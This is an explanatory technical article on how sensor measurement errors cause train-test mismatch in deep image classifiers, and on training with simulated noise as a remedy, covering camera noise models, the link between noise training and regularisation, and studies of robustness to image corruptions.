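# Sensor noise and train-test mismatch in deep networks, and training on simulated measurement errors as a remedy

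## How measurement errors reach a network and why they matter

A deep network is a program with many adjustable parameters, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. For an image classifier, each example is a photograph with a label, such as the name of the bird in it. The network's input is an array of numbers that a camera and several programs produce from light, so the numbers depend on the camera and the programs as well as on the bird.

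A measurement error is any difference between what a sensor should report and what reaches the network. Every photograph contains measurement errors, but problems usually start when the errors in use differ from those in the training data. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning in the Era of Edge Computing*, list varying sensor hardware, poor light, blur and background voices among the causes of such differences. They propose imitating this variation in the training data. When the imitated variation consists of measurement errors, the practice is noise training, in which developers add simulated or recorded errors to the training inputs and leave the labels unchanged.

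### From light to prediction

When a camera photographs a bird at dusk, the lens loses some detail because light is a wave, so each point of the bird spreads into a small spot. *Imaging for All-Day Wearable Smart Glasses* (Goesele, Andersen et al., 2025) gives the finest angle a lens can resolve as about 1.22 times the wavelength divided by the width of the opening. For green light and a 1-millimetre opening, that is roughly 2 arcminutes, twice as coarse as the human eye at its best. Poor focus and movement blur the picture further.

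The light then lands on the sensor, a grid of light-sensitive cells, one per pixel. Photons arrive at random moments, so two exposures of the same motionless bird give different counts, a variation called shot noise. Each pixel turns a fraction of its photons into electrons, and the circuitry converts the charge into a voltage, amplifies it and rounds it to a whole number. The electronics add read noise, and the rounding adds quantization noise. Some sensors also shift all the pixel values in a row by the same random amount, an effect that *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind* (2026) lists as banding noise.

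Each way of brightening a photograph taken at dusk has a drawback. A higher ISO setting (the sensor's sensitivity) can add noise, a slower shutter brings motion blur, and a wider aperture leaves less of the scene in focus (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2024, *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*).

What comes off the sensor is a raw image, normally with only one colour value per pixel. Software in the camera turns it into a picture. *A Reference-Free Framework for Evaluating Single-Frame ISP Pipelines* (2026) sets out a typical sequence, and each step can leave its own error:

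- White balance corrects for the colour of the light. A wrong estimate leaves a colour cast.
- Clipping cuts off values beyond the black and white levels, along with any detail there.
- Denoising removes grain and can smear feathers with it.
- Demosaicing fills in the two missing colours at each pixel and can produce false colours along edges.
- Colour conversion and tone mapping change colours and brightness. Lifting the shadows lifts their noise too.
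- JPEG compression discards fine detail and can leave visible blocks.

Before the image file reaches the network, one program decodes it and another shrinks it, often to 224 by 224 pixels. Different decoders and resizing methods produce slightly different numbers from the same file. The network then uses these numbers to compute a score for each possible label and predicts the label with the highest score.

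None of these later steps can recover what the sensor did not record. Ma, Laydevant and colleagues (2026), in *Machine vision with small numbers of detected photons per inference*, derive this from the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about its source. They simulated pictures of clothing at decreasing light levels, with ideal shot noise as the only error. Information about the label dropped quickly once a frame contained fewer than about 10,000 to 100,000 photons in total, and a network's accuracy dropped with it. The network had been trained on the noisy frames themselves, so there is a limit to what noise training can achieve.

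### Random noise, systematic error and faults

Sensor noise is the part of measurement error that varies randomly from one reading to the next. Averaging many exposures of a still scene reduces it. Systematic error repeats across readings. An offset adds the same amount to every reading, a wrong gain multiplies every reading by the same factor, and a colour cast is a wrong gain in one colour channel. Averaging does not reduce these errors, but a correction can often remove them once their form is known. A fault, such as a dead pixel or a missing colour channel, replaces the reading with a value that has little or nothing to do with the scene.

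The boundaries between types of measurement error are less clear in practice. The European Machine Vision Association's standard for describing cameras (EMVA, 2021) calls small differences in offset and gain between pixels "nonuniformity". It advises against the common name "fixed pattern noise" because these differences do not vary in time. It also leaves "defective pixel" undefined because applications differ too much in what they can tolerate.

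Each kind of error can seriously reduce accuracy. Rodner, Simon and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Recognition in the Noisy Wild*, tested networks that are now old on photographs of birds, flowers and pets. Random changes in brightness with a standard deviation of 16, on a 0–255 scale, halved one network's accuracy on flowers, from 87.0% to 43.6%. Simulating faults by setting only 4% of pixels to zero lowered accuracy on birds by 20% for two networks and by 10% for a third, though a person would hardly notice the change.

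*Hardwired Distributed Processing Units for Inference* (2026) gives an example of systematic error. It describes a small board whose built-in camera produces frames with a narrow range of grey levels that was absent from the training images. Reducing dashcam frames to the same contrast lowered accuracy to 47.7% on one test set and 67.0% on another. A circuit that stretches the contrast before the frames reach the network raised both to about 78%, but slightly lowered accuracy on images that already used the full range. Training with noise may be the wrong remedy when such a simple correction exists.

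### The camera noise model

For raw images there is a standard model of the random part. It gives the variance of a pixel's reading (the square of its standard deviation) as a straight line:

σ² = a·s + b

Here s is the pixel's average signal above its reading in the dark, a·s is the part that depends on the signal, and b is a constant.

The first term comes from the photons, whose counts follow a Poisson distribution. The variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean, so a pixel that collects n electrons on average has a variance of n. If the camera reports K grey levels per electron, the signal is s = K·n and the variance is K²·n, which equals K·s. The slope a is therefore the camera's gain K. In EMVA's version, the constant is b = K²·σ_d² + 1/12, where σ_d is the noise of the electronics in electrons and 1/12 is the variance from rounding to whole grey levels.

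For a hypothetical camera that reports 0.25 grey levels per electron and has electronic noise of 5 electrons, the constant is 0.0625 × 25 + 0.083, or about 1.65.

| | Bright pixel | Dark pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Electrons collected, on average | 10,000 | 20 |
| Signal s, in grey levels | 2,500 | 5 |
| Signal-dependent variance, a·s | 625 | 1.25 |
| Constant variance, b | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| Standard deviation σ, in grey levels | 25.0 | 1.7 |
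| Signal divided by σ | 100 | 2.9 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels | 40 | 9.4 |

The signal-to-noise ratio is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise, here (s/σ)². The bright pixel's noise is about 15 times the dark pixel's in absolute terms, but it is 1% of the signal, compared with 34% for the dark pixel. If software multiplies the shadows by 20 to make the bird visible, the dark pixel's value becomes 100, with a standard deviation of 34.

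Engineers can measure both parameters. *Combining Pre- and Post-Demosaicking Noise Removal for RAW Video* (2024) describes the usual method for a given ISO setting, which is to photograph an evenly lit surface, take frames that record the sensor's fixed offset, and fit a line to the variances.

The model assumes that errors in neighbouring pixels are independent, but EMVA warns that demosaicing, denoising and sharpening break this assumption. Noise in a finished JPEG is therefore different from noise in a raw image, and adding equally strong, independent noise to every pixel of a JPEG imitates neither very well. Ma and colleagues add that simple additive noise is a poor substitute for random counts in extreme darkness, near one photon per reading.

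### Why an ordinary test misses the problem

In train-test mismatch, inputs are distributed differently in training and in use, while the right answer for a given scene stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift. Eastwood, Mason and colleagues (2021), in *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration*, study the case where the measuring system changes. In their notation, a measuring process m turns a scene L into an input m(L), with m_s used in training and m_t in deployment. A new hospital scanner, for example, changes m but not the patient's disease. They contrast this with concept shift, where a category changes meaning. In one popular dataset, "desk chair" covers different sorts of object in the two halves.

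Developers usually collect one body of data, set aside a random part as a test set and train on the rest. Both parts then come from the same process m_s. However large the test set is, it contains no input from m_t, so its score estimates accuracy only under m_s. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found that networks that differed only in their random training seed, and scored equally well on the ordinary test, could behave quite differently on deliberately shifted inputs. The ordinary score gives no basis for choosing between such networks.

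To measure how large the gap can be, Baek and colleagues displayed 1,000 test pictures on a screen in a dark room and photographed them with the room lights on and off. ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, scored 86.3% on the original files and 32.2% on photographs taken with automatic exposure. With the best manual setting, chosen in hindsight, it scored 80.1%. Photographing a screen is not the same as photographing objects, so the size of the drop may be different for everyday pictures. But the labels were identical throughout, and the drop could not have been predicted from the score on the original files.

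### Wrong labels and deliberate attacks

Label error is also called noise, but it is a different problem from measurement error. If a sharp photograph of a heron is labelled "egret", the input is fine but the label is wrong, so training pushes the weights towards a mistake. Training on simulated measurement errors does not correct wrong labels, and it relies on the labels being right.

An adversarial perturbation is a small change that an attacker computes to make a particular network fail. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) measure robustness to ordinary errors by the network's average accuracy over the errors that occur, and robustness to attacks by its accuracy under the worst change of a limited size.

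Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that random noise must be about √d times as large as the worst-case change to alter a prediction, where d is the number of input values. Their proof requires the boundary between two labels to be nearly flat. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary then matters, and for a random direction in d dimensions that part is about 1/√d of the noise's size. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the factor is about 388. A network can therefore withstand a good deal of sensor noise and still fail when an attacker makes a tiny change to the input.

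### Noise training, step by step

Data augmentation is the practice of making extra training examples by altering existing ones in ways that leave the right answer unchanged, for instance by mirroring a photograph. Noise training applies the idea to measurement errors. In its basic form, the training program repeats five steps:

1. Take a training input x with its label y.
2. Draw an error type at random from a list, such as shot noise, blur, a colour cast or no error at all.
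3. Draw a severity.
4. Apply that error to x, with fresh random numbers, to obtain x′.
5. Run the network on x′, compare its output with the unchanged label y, and adjust the weights to reduce the difference.

Over many rounds, this training minimises the average loss on corrupted inputs instead of the loss on the originals, so the network also learns a different function. In matched training, the simulated errors are only of the kind and amount that the network will encounter in use.

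The severity of the simulated errors needs an upper limit, because training assumes that the label still fits the input. If the object is no longer recognisable, training rewards the network for guessing. *ImageNet-C*, the test collection of Hendrycks and Dietterich, has five severity levels, and *SwordBench* (2026) left out the fifth because the object was often unrecognisable.

Where the error enters the imaging chain also matters. *Rawgment* (2022) uses a camera noise model to add noise to raw images, and it accounts for the noise already in a training photograph. The variances of independent errors add up, so the program can add just enough noise to reach the intended total.

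Rodner and colleagues tried a much cruder version, setting each input value to zero with a probability of 10% during training. This greatly improved accuracy on noisy photographs but reduced it on noise-free ones. They recommended the method only where the inputs a network receives in use are much noisier than its training data.

### Three measurements

Judging whether noise training worked takes at least three numbers, and many studies give only one or two of them.

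**Accuracy against severity.** A corruption is a defined way of degrading an input, usually with a severity setting. Testers apply it to every test input at a fixed severity, measure the share of correct answers, and repeat this at each level. *ImageNet-C* applies 15 corruptions at five levels each. Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a network's errors over the five levels and divide by the errors of AlexNet, an older network. Summary scores like this can hide large losses on a few corruptions. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested models that answer questions about images, using 133 kinds and degrees of degradation. One model lost more than a tenth of its accuracy under only 13 of them. Severity levels are also not comparable across corruptions. On average, mild frosted-glass blur lowered accuracy by 8.1 percentage points, while severe darkening lowered it by 1.6.

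**Clean accuracy** is the accuracy on inputs without added errors, and a drop in it is the drawback of noise training. The original photographs already contain some noise and compression, so "clean" is relative.

**Accuracy on held-out corruptions.** A held-out corruption is one that appears in testing but not in training. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the corruptions in *ImageNet-C*, because the collection is meant to measure how well networks handle novel ones. Deciding which corruptions are novel takes some judgement. For example, shot noise is technically new to a network trained on Gaussian noise, but the two are almost the same in a bright, evenly lit image.

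## What training on noisy inputs does to the learned function

Training on noisy inputs usually makes a network less sensitive to its input. This reduces the errors that noise causes but can also weaken the network's response to the signal. We can calculate both effects exactly for a predictor with one input and one weight.

### A predictor with one weight

Let X be the quantity to predict, such as a room's temperature relative to its long-run average, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A sensor reports X plus independent noise with mean 0 and variance s. (From here on, s is the noise variance, not the signal as in the camera model.) The predictor multiplies the reading by a slope w, and training picks the w that minimizes the average squared error.

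The prediction misses X by (1 − w)·X − w·noise. Signal and noise are independent, so their average squares add up:

error = (1 − w)² + w²·s

The first part of the error comes from shrinking the signal, and the second from letting noise through. With clean training data, s is 0, so the best slope is 1 and the predictor repeats the reading. Its error on the noisy sensor then equals that sensor's s.

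Matched training uses noisy readings, with the correct values of X as labels. The error is smallest where its derivative, −2(1 − w) + 2ws, is zero. This gives a slope of w = 1/(1 + s) and an error of s/(1 + s). For s = 1, the slope is 1/2 and the error falls from 1.0 to 0.5. No linear predictor does better, since adding a constant to the prediction would add its square to the error. If X and the noise are both Gaussian, no nonlinear function does better either. But the predictor also halves clean readings, so its error on them rises from 0 to 0.25.

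Developers can reduce the added error on clean inputs by mixing clean and noisy examples in training. With equal shares of each, the average training error is (1 − w)² + w²·s/2, the same as for noise of variance s/2. For s = 1, the learned slope w becomes 2/3. The table gives the squared error for four ways of training.

| Training inputs | Slope | Error on clean readings | Error at s = 0.25 | Error at s = 1 |
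|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Noisy, s = 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Half clean, half noisy (s = 1) | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| Noisy, s = 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.50 |

Training with too much noise can be worse than training with none. When the noise variance in use is 0.25, the predictor trained at s = 1 has an error of 0.31, compared with 0.25 for the one trained on clean data. By the same formula, training at noise variance s reduces the error only if the variance in use is above s/(2 + s), which is 1/3 for s = 1.

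Noise training is also a poor remedy for systematic error. Suppose the sensor has no random noise but always reads 1 too high. The error is then (1 − w)² + w², the same as for random noise of variance 1, so noise training at s = 1 lowers it from 1 to 0.5. Calibrating the sensor by subtracting 1 from every reading lowers the error to zero without shrinking the signal.

### The same effect with many weights

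Training on noisy readings minimises the error on clean readings, (1 − w)², plus a penalty s·w². This is ridge regression, which adds a multiple of the squared weights to the loss. *On gradient descent training under data augmentation with on-line noisy copies* (Hagiwara, 2022) extends the result to linear regression with any number of inputs. If every training step uses K freshly drawn noisy copies alongside each original, the average step is approximately a ridge regression step with K/(K + 1) of the penalty for training on noisy copies alone. For K = 1 this is one half, which matches the half-clean, half-noisy row above.

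Extra copies also made training faster in some set-ups, because similar data came up several times per round. In linear regression, Hagiwara found no other benefit from the larger number of examples.

The noise has to be drawn again each time an example is used. If a developer draws it once and stores the noisy copies, the weights can adapt to those particular random values, which do not recur in new data. In Hagiwara's experiments, stored and fresh noise had very similar effects when there were fewer weights than examples. With more weights than examples, which is common in deep networks, the predictor overfitted the stored noise.

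### Small noise as a penalty on steepness

A deep network computes a curved function, so its slope varies with the input. *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) showed that training with small input noise acts as a penalty on the local slope. Let f(x) be the network's output for an input x, t the label, and r = f(x) − t the residual. Let ξ be the noise added to x, independent across the input values, with mean 0 and variance s in each. The derivation has three steps.

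1. Expand the output in a Taylor series: f(x + ξ) ≈ f(x) + ξ·∇f + ½ξᵀHξ. The gradient ∇f lists the slopes of f with respect to each input value, and H is the table of second derivatives.
2. Subtract t, square the result and keep terms up to the second power of the noise: r² + 2r(ξ·∇f) + (ξ·∇f)² + r·ξᵀHξ.
3. Average over the noise. The second term disappears because the noise has mean 0. Products of two different noise values also average to 0, and the square of each value averages to s.

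The result is

average loss ≈ r² + s·(‖∇f‖² + r·∇²f)

Here ‖∇f‖² is the squared length of the gradient, and ∇²f, the Laplacian, is the sum of the second derivatives along each input. (Bishop's printed formula has an extra factor of ½ on the residual term. The expansion does not produce it, and his conclusion does not depend on it.)

The residual term can be negative, which makes it awkward. Bishop showed that it becomes negligible at the minimum if the network is flexible enough and the data are plentiful. Without noise, the best output for each input is the average label for that input. Small noise moves this optimum by an amount proportional to s, so the residual averaged over the labels is also proportional to s, although individual residuals can still be large. The term multiplies this average by s, so it contributes only on the order of s².

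The remaining penalty, s·‖∇f‖², is a form of Tikhonov regularisation, which favours smooth functions. According to *Staying on the Manifold* (2025), training then converges to a function that is flat around the training points. In the one-weight example, the gradient is w everywhere and the Laplacian is 0, so the formula gives s·w², which is exact at any noise level.

Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy, a loss based on the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. For this loss, Bishop's penalty is the squared gradient of the predicted probability p, divided by p(1 − p). If the network computes p by passing a score through the logistic function, the penalty equals p(1 − p) times the squared gradient of the score. The factor p(1 − p) is largest at p = ½ and close to 0 for confident predictions, so small noise flattens the score mainly where the network is uncertain.

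Real sensor noise is rarely equal across inputs. In a raw image, the noise variance grows with pixel brightness. The expansion weights each squared slope by the noise variance of that pixel, so training on simulated camera noise penalises sensitivity to bright pixels more than to dark ones, unlike training with equally strong noise on every pixel.

Bishop suggested minimising the penalised loss directly instead of adding noise. Alfadly, Bibi and Ghanem (2019) took a related approach in *Analytical Moment Regularizer for Gaussian Robust Networks*, using a formula to approximate the network's average output under Gaussian noise. They argue that inputs with many values need many noisy copies, because a few random draws estimate the average loss poorly. On small image classifiers, their method improved robustness about as much as enlarging the training set 3 to 21 times with noisy copies.

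### Where the approximation fails

For f(x) = x² at x = 0, with a label of 0, the residual and the gradient are both 0, so Bishop's formula predicts no extra loss. But Gaussian noise with variance s adds an average of 3s² to the squared error, which is 0.0003 for s = 0.01 and 3 for s = 1. *Noise & pattern* (2025) gives a more recent version of the expansion, which also leaves a remainder on the order of s². This remainder is negligible only when the noise is small.

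Many networks compute functions made of linear pieces joined at sharp bends. The second derivatives are 0 inside each piece, so a Taylor expansion around a training point misses any bend that the noise can move the input across.

The derivation also assumes that the noise has a mean of 0. For a constant offset b, the term 2r(b·∇f) does not average out, and its effect depends on whether the offset pushes the output towards the label or away from it. Blur and missing colour channels depend on the picture, so independent additive noise does not describe them.

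An experiment in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) suggests that noise training in practice often goes beyond the small-noise range. Kireev and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten categories. They trained some classifiers with Gaussian noise and others with a direct penalty on the gradient of the loss, tuning the strength of each method separately. The gradient penalty had only a limited effect and could not account for the gains from noise.

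Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per value, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves each 3,072-value picture a total distance of about 0.1 × √3072, or 5.5. A linear approximation around the original picture may not be accurate that far away. Bishop's result explains why training with noise smooths a function, but it does not predict how much a deep network gains from strong noise.

### When the cost on clean inputs can shrink

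The one-weight predictor loses accuracy on clean readings because it applies the same slope to all readings. If it also received the noise level, it could use a slope of 1 for clean readings and 1/2 for readings with s = 1. Its errors would then be 0 and 0.5, the lowest possible in each case. Some image-denoising networks do receive the noise level. FFDNet, for example, takes a map of it as an extra input.

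A network that isn't given the noise level may be able to infer it from the input. *A statistical theory for blind denoising* (Shen, 2026) gives the best predictor under squared error, which averages the best predictions for each possible noise level, weighting each by the probability of that level given the input.

Suppose half of all readings are clean, half have noise with s = 1, and the signal and noise are both Gaussian. A reading of 3 is then 87% likely to be noisy, so the best prediction is 0.13 × 3 + 0.87 × 1.5, or about 1.7. A reading near 0 is 59% likely to be clean, so the best slope there is about 0.79. The best predictor is therefore a curve, and it is slightly more accurate than the straight line with slope 2/3. The improvement is small because a single reading contains little information about its noise level, so most of the extra error from not knowing that level remains.

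More readings give a more accurate estimate of the noise variance. If a sensor array delivers d independent readings, each with signal variance 1 and the same noise variance s, the average squared reading minus 1 estimates s with a standard error of (1 + s)·√(2/d). For s = 1, the standard error is 2 with two readings, which makes the estimate useless, and 0.007 with 150,528 readings, the number of values in a typical network's input image.

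Image pixels are not independent, though, and Shen shows that a large number of inputs is not enough by itself to estimate the noise well, because the signal can vary in ways that look like a change in the noise. A sharp photograph of fine gravel, for example, may resemble a noisy photograph of a smooth surface. One favourable case is data with low intrinsic dimension k, roughly the number of independent ways the clean inputs vary. The average squared error of the best noise estimate is then on the order of 1/d + k²/d², ignoring logarithmic factors, so it is small when k is much smaller than d.

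Kadkhodaie, Pooladian and colleagues (2026), in *Blind denoising diffusion models and the blessings of dimensionality*, illustrated this with artificial data that varied in only two dimensions. When the inputs also had two dimensions, estimates of the noise level scattered widely, and a generator that relied on them failed to reproduce the data. With 500-dimensional inputs, the estimates clustered tightly and the generator worked, because the other 498 dimensions contained only noise and could be used to estimate its level.

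Real images seem closer to the favourable case. *Is Noise Conditioning Necessary for Denoising Generative Models?* (2025) compared image generators that were given the noise level with generators that were not. Many still performed well without it, and some performed better. These studies concern generators rather than classifiers, and Gaussian noise of equal strength in every pixel. The weighted average also applies to a classifier's probabilities, but the noise level may be harder to infer when compression or denoising software has altered the noise.

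Even when the information is there, the network may not learn to use it. *A Scalable Training Strategy for Blind Multi-Distribution Noise Removal* (2023) found that a denoiser trained equally on all noise levels smoothed its inputs too much. It did worse at low noise, but better at high noise, than a denoiser whose training adapted the mix of levels. In *One Size Fits All*, Gnanasambandam and Chan (2020) treat the choice of mix as a minimax problem, in which the aim is to make the worst case as good as possible.

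Kireev and colleagues call a related failure "σ-overfitting". A classifier trained only on images with noise of standard deviation 0.05 had its lowest loss near that level and a higher loss on cleaner images. Leaving half of the training images clean reduced the problem and raised accuracy on clean images from 92.5% to 93.2%. But training on two noise levels does not guarantee good results at the levels between them. On larger photographs, a network trained on a mixture of clean and noisy images had a loss at an intermediate standard deviation of 0.2 that was about 1.6 times its loss at 0.45.

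### From errors in noise to the nearest mistake

If noise training flattens a classifier's score around the training images, an image has to change more before the predicted label changes. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give an exact relation between the error rate in noise and the distance to the nearest mistake when the boundary between two labels is flat.

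Take a correctly classified image at distance D from the boundary, and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value. As in the proof by Fawzi and colleagues, only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. This part also has standard deviation σ, however many values the image has. The classifier makes a mistake when it exceeds D, so the error rate is μ = Φ(−D/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. Solving for the distance gives

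D = −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ)

For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33 and the nearest misclassified input is 0.23 away. The noise in a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of 5.54, about 24 times that distance.

Under the formula, cutting the error rate in noise from 1% to 0.1% increases the distance only from 0.23 to 0.31, so better accuracy in noise gives limited protection against attacks.

Real boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues compared the formula with trained classifiers. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the classifier got 1% of noisy copies wrong, then searched for the nearest misclassified input. For most images, the distance to that input was close to the flat-boundary prediction, both in ordinary networks and in networks trained on noise. Noise training increased both this distance and the tolerable noise level. Adversarial training, which uses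 deliberately harmful changes instead of random ones, had a larger effect on the distance and a smaller effect on the tolerable noise level. The search may miss closer misclassified inputs, so the measured distances are upper limits.

A related theorem needs no assumption about the boundary. If a classifier is wrong on a share μ of the noisy versions of an image, and μ is below one half, then at least half of them are within −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ) of a mistake. The theorem does not bound the distance from the original image to a mistake.

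Noise training did not bring the error rate on new images close to zero. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained and tested with noise of standard deviation 0.15 reached 77.5% accuracy on new images. It reached 99.9% on its training images, even though fresh noise was added to them in every round.

### When the training data are already noisy

So far the developer has added noise to clean inputs, but often only noisy measurements exist. If the sensor in use has the same error distribution as the one that collected the training data, ordinary training is already matched training. In the one-weight example, it gives the slope 1/(1 + s) without simulated noise, and adding noise would make the slope too shallow. If the sensor in use is noisier, the developer should add only enough noise to make up the difference in variance.

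Spicker, Hutchinson and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges for predictive modeling with neural network techniques using error-prone dietary intake data*, studied this situation in nutrition research, where researchers predict outcomes such as blood pressure from people's reports of what they ate in the past 24 hours. Each report is a noisy measurement of a person's usual diet because what they eat on a single day differs from it. Spicker and colleagues point out that a model trained on such data is valid for another population only if the errors there have the same distribution.

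Noise in the recorded measurements makes overfitting worse. It raises the lowest error any model can reach on new people, but a flexible network can still fit the training data about as closely as before. Each person's random errors stay the same throughout training, so the network can learn them along with the real pattern. Adding fresh simulated noise would make those errors harder to learn, but it would also push the total noise in training above the level present when the network is used.

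Spicker and colleagues found signs of overfitting in data on 10,554 adults from a US health survey. They predicted diastolic blood pressure from reported sodium and potassium intake and characteristics such as age. A network that received two daily reports as separate inputs had the lowest training error of all the models, at 129.1, but its test error on new people was 142.9. A carefully built linear regression had a training error of 132.3 and a test error of 142.1. The test errors are too close to rank the two models on one split of the data, but the network's training advantage clearly did not carry over to new people.

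In a simulation with a strongly curved relationship, a network did much better than linear regression when the inputs were exact. Measurement error removed this advantage completely. Noise blurs the relationship between the reading and the outcome, so a flexible model has less curvature to fit.

A more reliable remedy is to measure again. Averaging k independent readings divides the noise variance by k. For the one-weight predictor with s = 1, this gives:

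| Readings averaged | Noise variance | Best slope | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

More training examples cannot replace repeat measurements. Spicker and colleagues split the avoidable error into two parts. One shrinks in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of repeats, and the other shrinks, at best, almost in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of people. The first part remains even if the number of people is unlimited.

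In simulations that divided a fixed total number of measurements between people and days, using fewer people and more days for each worked better with 60,000 or 120,000 measurements. It did not with 12,000, probably because too few people were left to train the network. Averaging works best when the errors add to the true value. If they multiply it, taking logarithms before averaging reduces the noise further.

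The number of readings averaged for each input has to be the same in training and in use. A predictor trained on averages of four readings has a slope of 0.80. If it then receives single readings, its error is 0.68, compared with 0.50 for a predictor trained on single readings.

If the sensor in use is less noisy than the one that collected the training data, the learned slope is too shallow, and the developer needs the function that clean inputs would have given. One established method, simulation-extrapolation, adds more noise to see how the result changes. In the example with s = 1, raising the total noise variance from 1 to 2 and then 3 lowers the slope from 1/2 to 1/3 and then 1/4, so the inverse of the slope rises from 2 to 3 and then 4. Extending this line back to zero noise gives an inverse of 1, and so the correct slope of 1.

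For curved functions, Hu, Ke and Liu (2020), in *Measurement error models*, train one network to represent the clean-input function. Alongside it, they train others to estimate how the true inputs are distributed and which true input probably produced each reading. In their tests, this matched or beat the best classical method in nearly all settings. The method requires knowing the distribution of the measurement errors, which often has to be estimated from separate data.

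## Does training on one kind of image noise protect against another?

Developers can rarely list every error a camera will make in use, so the value of noise training depends partly on whether it also helps with errors absent from training. In theory, flattening a network's response should help with many kinds of error, because it makes the network less sensitive to small changes of any kind. But a network can also adapt to the particular noise in its training data, as σ-overfitting shows. Experiments since 2018 have had mixed results.

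### People and networks on distorted photographs

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues first compared people with three image classifiers. Observers in a laboratory saw each distorted photograph for 200 milliseconds, followed by a pattern of noise that limited how long the brain could keep processing the image. They then chose one of 16 categories, such as dog, car or chair. Twelve experiments with different distortions, most with five or six observers, produced 82,880 trials.

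People and networks did about equally well when only the colours changed. People were more accurate under the other distortions, slightly so for low contrast and by a larger margin for noise, blur and rotation. As the distortions grew stronger, the networks' mistakes also became concentrated in a few categories. For example, ResNet-152 labelled almost all pictures with strong noise "bottle".

Geirhos and colleagues then trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on distorted photographs. Networks trained on a single distortion, at strengths drawn at random from those in the tests, consistently beat the human observers on that distortion by a large margin.

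Training a network on one kind of noise did not protect it against other kinds. Uniform noise adds a random amount between two fixed limits to each pixel, and salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white. The two look very similar to people, but a network trained on either one scored close to chance on the other.

Training on more kinds of distortion made little difference. Two networks were each trained on every distortion in this part of the study except one of the two noises. They reached high accuracy on everything in their training data, but only about 11 to 14% on the missing noise. Random guessing would score 6.25%, and a network trained on the missing noise scored over 70%. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that training on distortions may not be enough, because nobody can train on every possible distortion.

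### *ImageNet-C* and a different result

The following year, Hendrycks and Dietterich gave researchers a common test with *ImageNet-C*. It starts from the validation photographs of ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories, and applies 15 corruptions from four groups:

- **Noise:** Gaussian noise, shot noise and impulse noise, which is a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise.
- **Blur:** poor focus, frosted glass, camera motion and zooming.
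- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness.
- **Digital:** changes in contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

The published files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so even the pictures with Gaussian noise contain some compression error.

The rule against training on the test corruptions allows other distortions, such as uniform noise, so a developer can follow it and still train on noise that closely resembles the Gaussian noise in the test.

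Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, used this test to challenge the earlier result. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, adding Gaussian noise to half the images in each batch and leaving the other half clean. The best standard deviation was about 0.5 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, higher than the 0.38 of the strongest Gaussian noise in *ImageNet-C*.

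Average accuracy on *ImageNet-C* rose from 39.2% to 49.4%. Part of this gain comes from testing on noise similar to that used in training, since Gaussian noise is one of the 15 corruptions and shot and impulse noise resemble it. The other 12 are a better test of whether the protection extends to other kinds of corruption, and accuracy on them rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed, from 76.1% to 75.9%.

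Rusak and colleagues also trained a network on speckle noise, which is stronger in brighter pixels and is not among the 15 corruptions. The network's average accuracy on all 15 was 46.4%, and its accuracy on impulse noise rose from 24% to 49%. Impulse noise is very similar to salt-and-pepper noise, so this result is nearly the opposite of what Geirhos and colleagues had found.

Training on noise closer to the test noise helped less with other kinds of corruption. When the training noise varied over the five strengths that *ImageNet-C* uses for Gaussian noise, accuracy on the three noise corruptions was 64% to 67%, compared with 57% to 59% when training used the single strength of 0.5. Accuracy on the other 12 corruptions was only 45.2%.

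The exact distribution of the noise seems to matter less than its strength. In another experiment, a second network learned to generate the noise that most increased the classifier's errors, drawing a separate random value for each pixel. Training the classifier against this noise raised its accuracy on the 12 other corruptions to 47.7%, only 0.6 points higher than with plain Gaussian noise.

### Why the results differed

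Rusak and colleagues suggest that their results may differ from earlier ones because they used milder noise, fine-tuned networks instead of training them from scratch, and included clean images in half of each batch. Some of these explanations have stronger evidence than others.

The noise in the 2018 study was strong. In the test where uniform noise was left out of training, the noise values ranged from −0.35 to 0.35, a standard deviation of 0.35/√3 = 0.20. The pictures had already been converted to greyscale and reduced to 30% of their original contrast, so this noise gave the same signal-to-noise ratio as noise of 0.20/0.3 = 0.67 at full contrast. A network could have gained some protection against milder noise and still have failed this test.

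However, Rusak and colleagues did not repeat the 2018 experiment with weaker noise, so the explanation based on severity remains untested. Strong training noise cannot be harmful in itself, because their best setting used stronger noise than any in the test.

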